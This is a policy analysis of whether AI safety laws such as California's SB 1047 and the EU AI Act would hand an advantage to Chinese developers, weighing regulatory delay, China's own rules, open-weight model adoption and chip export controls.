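The state laws can show how much safety rules burden American developers, but not whether foreign rivals benefit. Opponents of SB 1047 predicted that China would, and companies that wanted the AI Act delayed feared losing ground to both China and the United States. China would gain only if a rule slowed the companies it covers by a lot compared with their lead, Chinese developers faced no comparable burden at home, and the rule did not bind them when they sold in the same market.

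### What opponents of SB 1047 said about China

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made the claim most bluntly, without supporting it. Its website, stopsb1047.com, said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development" and offered Californians a form letter to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

In a letter to Senator Wiener, a16z (2024) wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" with the best American models, and cited one article in *The New York Times*. The article is evidence that the American lead was shrinking before the bill existed, but not that the bill would shrink it further. The firm also listed China among the places where California's developers might go. Its footnote cites two presidential orders, one on foreign access to Americans' sensitive data and one on the threat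 from Chinese software, but neither is evidence that American developers would move to China.

On 6 September, fourteen business associations asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. They wrote that the bill "opens the door for other countries to dominate the future of AI" (California Chamber of Commerce, 2024), but named no country and gave no example. They added that the bill would stop Californian companies from building AI that could defend against dangerous models made elsewhere. An investor writing in Government Technology argued that no legislation would make China "play by the same rules", but the investor's example of a project driven out of California was a green cement business that moved to Utah.

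OpenAI argued that a federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over "countries like China", which is an argument about which government should write the rules. A federal law with the same duties as SB 1047 would slow a developer just as much, unless it also replaced conflicting state laws. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill, and pointed to support from two former defence officials, Jack Shanahan and Andrew Weber (Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*). Their support shows that people with national security experience disagreed about the bill, but neither they nor OpenAI measured how it would affect the US lead over China.

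Two Californian members of Congress were more careful, telling the speaker of the State Assembly that the United States led China in AI but that the lead was "by no means guaranteed" (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). In an earlier letter, Representative Lofgren had described how rules could weaken that lead, arguing that liability would stop American companies from releasing open-weight models.

Newsom does not seem to have relied on the claim. The passages of his veto message quoted in Michigan Public's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill that divided Silicon Valley* do not mention any rival country.

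### Europe's two rivals

European companies had no lead to protect, so they feared falling further behind. *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a ‘critical productivity gap’* (Shin, 2023) reported that their main worry was the gap with the United States.

By July 2025 China was also being named as a rival. SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025) described the chief executives' letter as a warning that Europe might not keep pace with China and the United States. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* quotes more general wording about Europe's competitiveness "in the global AI race". In the same week, the heads of more than 30 start-ups warned that inconsistent national enforcement of the Act would favour better-funded American companies. None of these accounts includes an estimate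 of how much ground Europe would lose, or to whom.

### How long a safety rule would delay a developer

For a company that can spend $100 million on one model, delay matters more in a race than the price of an audit. No opponent estimated how many weeks SB 1047 would add. Many of its duties, including the annual audit and the signed statement, would not have delayed a release, but the assessment for critical harm could have. It applied to internal use as well as sales, so a developer would have had to finish it before using a covered model for anything except training, evaluation or complying with the law. A laboratory that wanted its new model to write code for the next one would have had to complete the assessment first.

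Suppose the assessment takes two weeks. If engineers can train the next model in the meantime, the developer releases every model two weeks late, but the delay doesn't grow. If they need the finished model to train the next one, each generation adds another two weeks, so the developer is eight weeks behind after four generations. The bill would have delayed a company more if it relied heavily on its own models for research.

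SB 53 has no comparable waiting period, so how long SB 1047 would have delayed a model's release remains a guess. The delay would more plausibly have been weeks than years for a model that passed its tests, but a model that failed could have been held back much longer.

### How far behind Chinese developers are

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese AI (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They rejected the assumption that Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in areas critical to national security. Their main example is cybersecurity. In September an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. It did so about as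 well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

Five months is not much less than six, so the example is weaker evidence of a sudden change than the chairs suggest. It also concerns only one skill, and the gap may be wider or narrower in others. A two-week delay would use up about a tenth of a five-month lead, and an eight-week delay more than a third. The same rule would therefore use up a larger share of the lead as the gap narrows, which is a fair point in the opponents' favour.

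The Zhipu example also supports their argument that keeping a dangerous model off the market in one country may protect the public only until a developer elsewhere releases a similar one. Anyone could download the Chinese model, while most people could not use Mythos Preview. The months before such a release are still valuable if software companies use them to repair the flaws that these models can exploit.

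Chinese developers may also depend on the American models they are trying to match. The chairs write that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and replicate their abilities. If Chinese developers learn this way, delaying an American release also delays their access to its outputs, so an American developer that waited two weeks would lose less than two weeks of its lead.

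### What China requires of its own developers

Companies in China face significant restrictions on generative AI they offer to the public, contrary to what the analyst Rob Enderle told SiliconANGLE. He said European companies believed they were falling behind China, where companies had very few restrictions on how they used AI. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, make providers responsible for what their models produce, including whether it follows "core socialist values". A provider whose service could influence public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, companies have to register such a service before launching it. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content.

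The Chinese measures are stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, since SB 1047 required no permit to release a model. But they mainly protect political control and social stability. They do not require a developer to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and they don't cover research or services that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China. A Chinese laboratory could therefore use a new model internally without the wait that SB 1047 would have imposed.

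Chinese developers also receive help that may outweigh their regulatory costs. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help leading developers sustain heavy losses while charging very little. Their overall burden is probably lighter than the one SB 1047 would have imposed, but it is not zero, and nobody in either fight compared the two.

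### Whether the rules bind Chinese companies

On paper, SB 1047 treated Chinese and American developers alike, because it defined a developer as any company that trained a sufficiently large and expensive model, wherever it did so. But a company that trained a model in Hangzhou and only published it online might have won with a16z's argument that a state's laws stop at its borders. Even if the Attorney General had won, collecting a penalty from a company with no assets in the United States would have been difficult.

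The AI Act binds foreign companies more firmly because it applies to anyone who places a system or model on the EU market. Article 54 also requires non-EU providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, except for open-source models without systemic risk. A Chinese company that sells access to a frontier model in Europe therefore has the same main duties as Mistral. When the EU postponed the high-risk rules, it gave Chinese and American sellers the same extra time as European ones.

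The Act does leave Europeans at a disadvantage when they use AI to compete abroad. Suppose a German and a Chinese manufacturer compete in Brazil, and both use software to choose which job applicants to interview. The German company's supplier must eventually meet the high-risk requirements and may pass on the cost, while the Chinese company's supplier doesn't have to meet them if it sells only in China. Hiring software is a tiny part of a manufacturer's costs, however, so the effect on sales would be small unless the rules prevented the German company from using much more valuable systems.

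Both laws are hardest to enforce against published weights, because no authority can recall the copies.

### Open-weight models and the shift to Chinese ones

The strongest argument that SB 1047 would have helped China is about liability. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren wrote that smaller companies can use advanced models because bigger companies make them available. If the bigger companies became liable for misuse by strangers, she argued, their "natural response" would be to stop releasing open-source models, which could harm American competitiveness.

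Chinese models could then fill the gap. A Californian start-up that downloaded one would usually have had no duties under the bill. The Chinese company that published the weights might have had duties, but California could hardly have enforced them. The liability would therefore have deterred mainly American publishers.

The bill's $100 million training-cost threshold limits this argument. An American company could still have published any model trained for less without facing the bill's duties, and many businesses don't need a frontier model for tasks such as summarising support calls. The bill would therefore have affected the choice between American and Chinese models mainly near the frontier.

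SB 1047 never took effect, and American companies turned to Chinese open-weight models anyway. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls. DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operation for each. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said most of the others would be easier to replace.

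Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so American developers lost usage and influence here more than revenue. That may change, since new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

The venture firm a16z, which invests in open-source AI and would benefit from policies that support it, gives broader figures in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*. It writes that 80 per cent of developers building with open-source tools use Chinese ones. It also cites its own study with OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, in which Chinese open models reached 30 per cent of all AI usage in some weeks of 2025. The 30 per cent is a peak, and OpenRouter's traffic excludes people who use ChatGPT or other chatbots directly. The figures are still consistent with the companies'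 answers to the House investigators.

The chairs attribute the shift to low prices, easy customisation and performance close to the frontier, and to the lack of an American open-weight model with the same combination. They do not name an American safety rule as a cause in any of their five main findings. Blocking SB 1047 was therefore not enough to stop Chinese models from spreading through American companies.

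The bill could still have done harm. Suppose 100 American companies build products on open-weight models and 60 choose Chinese ones. If SB 1047 had been in force, American developers might have published fewer models, and 75 companies might have chosen Chinese ones. Or developers might have tested their models and published them all anyway, and the number would still have been 60. The House investigators could observe only what happened without the bill. If American companies had few competitive open models to choose from, losing even one more could have mattered a great deal.

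Developers still faced regulation after the veto, since SB 53 and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models both applied by early 2026, and some may have expected stricter laws to follow. But SB 53 left out the part of SB 1047 that Lofgren expected to end open releases, which was liability for what strangers do with published weights.

### A comparison with chip supply

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A shortage of chips could set a developer back much further than a safety test could. In its own letter, a16z cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computing used to train AI models was growing by a factor of 4.1 each year. On that trend, a developer that falls *t* years behind uses 1/4.1^*t* as much computing as those that have kept pace.

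| Delay | Equivalent share of the leaders' computing |
|---|---|
| Two weeks | 95 per cent |
| Eight weeks | 80 per cent |
| Six months | 49 per cent |
| One year | 24 per cent |

A two-week test would therefore set an American developer back about as much as losing 5 per cent of its computing. If export controls halved the computing a Chinese developer could use for a training run, they would set it back about six months, roughly the whole gap the House chairs discussed. To offset that delay, a safety rule would have to delay American developers by six months too.

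The comparison is rough, because the growth rate dates from 2024 and developers can make up for missing chips with better training methods or by learning from other companies' models. It is also unclear how much the controls have reduced Chinese computing, since Chinese companies have stockpiled chips, bought domestic ones and rented data centres abroad. But the calculation suggests that a government worried about its lead over China has more to gain from decisions about chips than from sparing its developers a few weeks of testing.

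SB 1047 might even have helped officials monitor foreign companies' use of rented chips. Operators of very large computing clusters would have had to record the identity, source of payment and business purpose of any customer buying enough computing to train a covered model, and show the records to the Attorney General on request. The bill did not forbid selling computing to Chinese developers, but officials could have used the records to identify those customers. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the checks would drive customers away from American cloud providers. Deterring customers who wanted to hide a training run from the US government would have been part of the purpose, but honest customers with privacy concerns might have left too.
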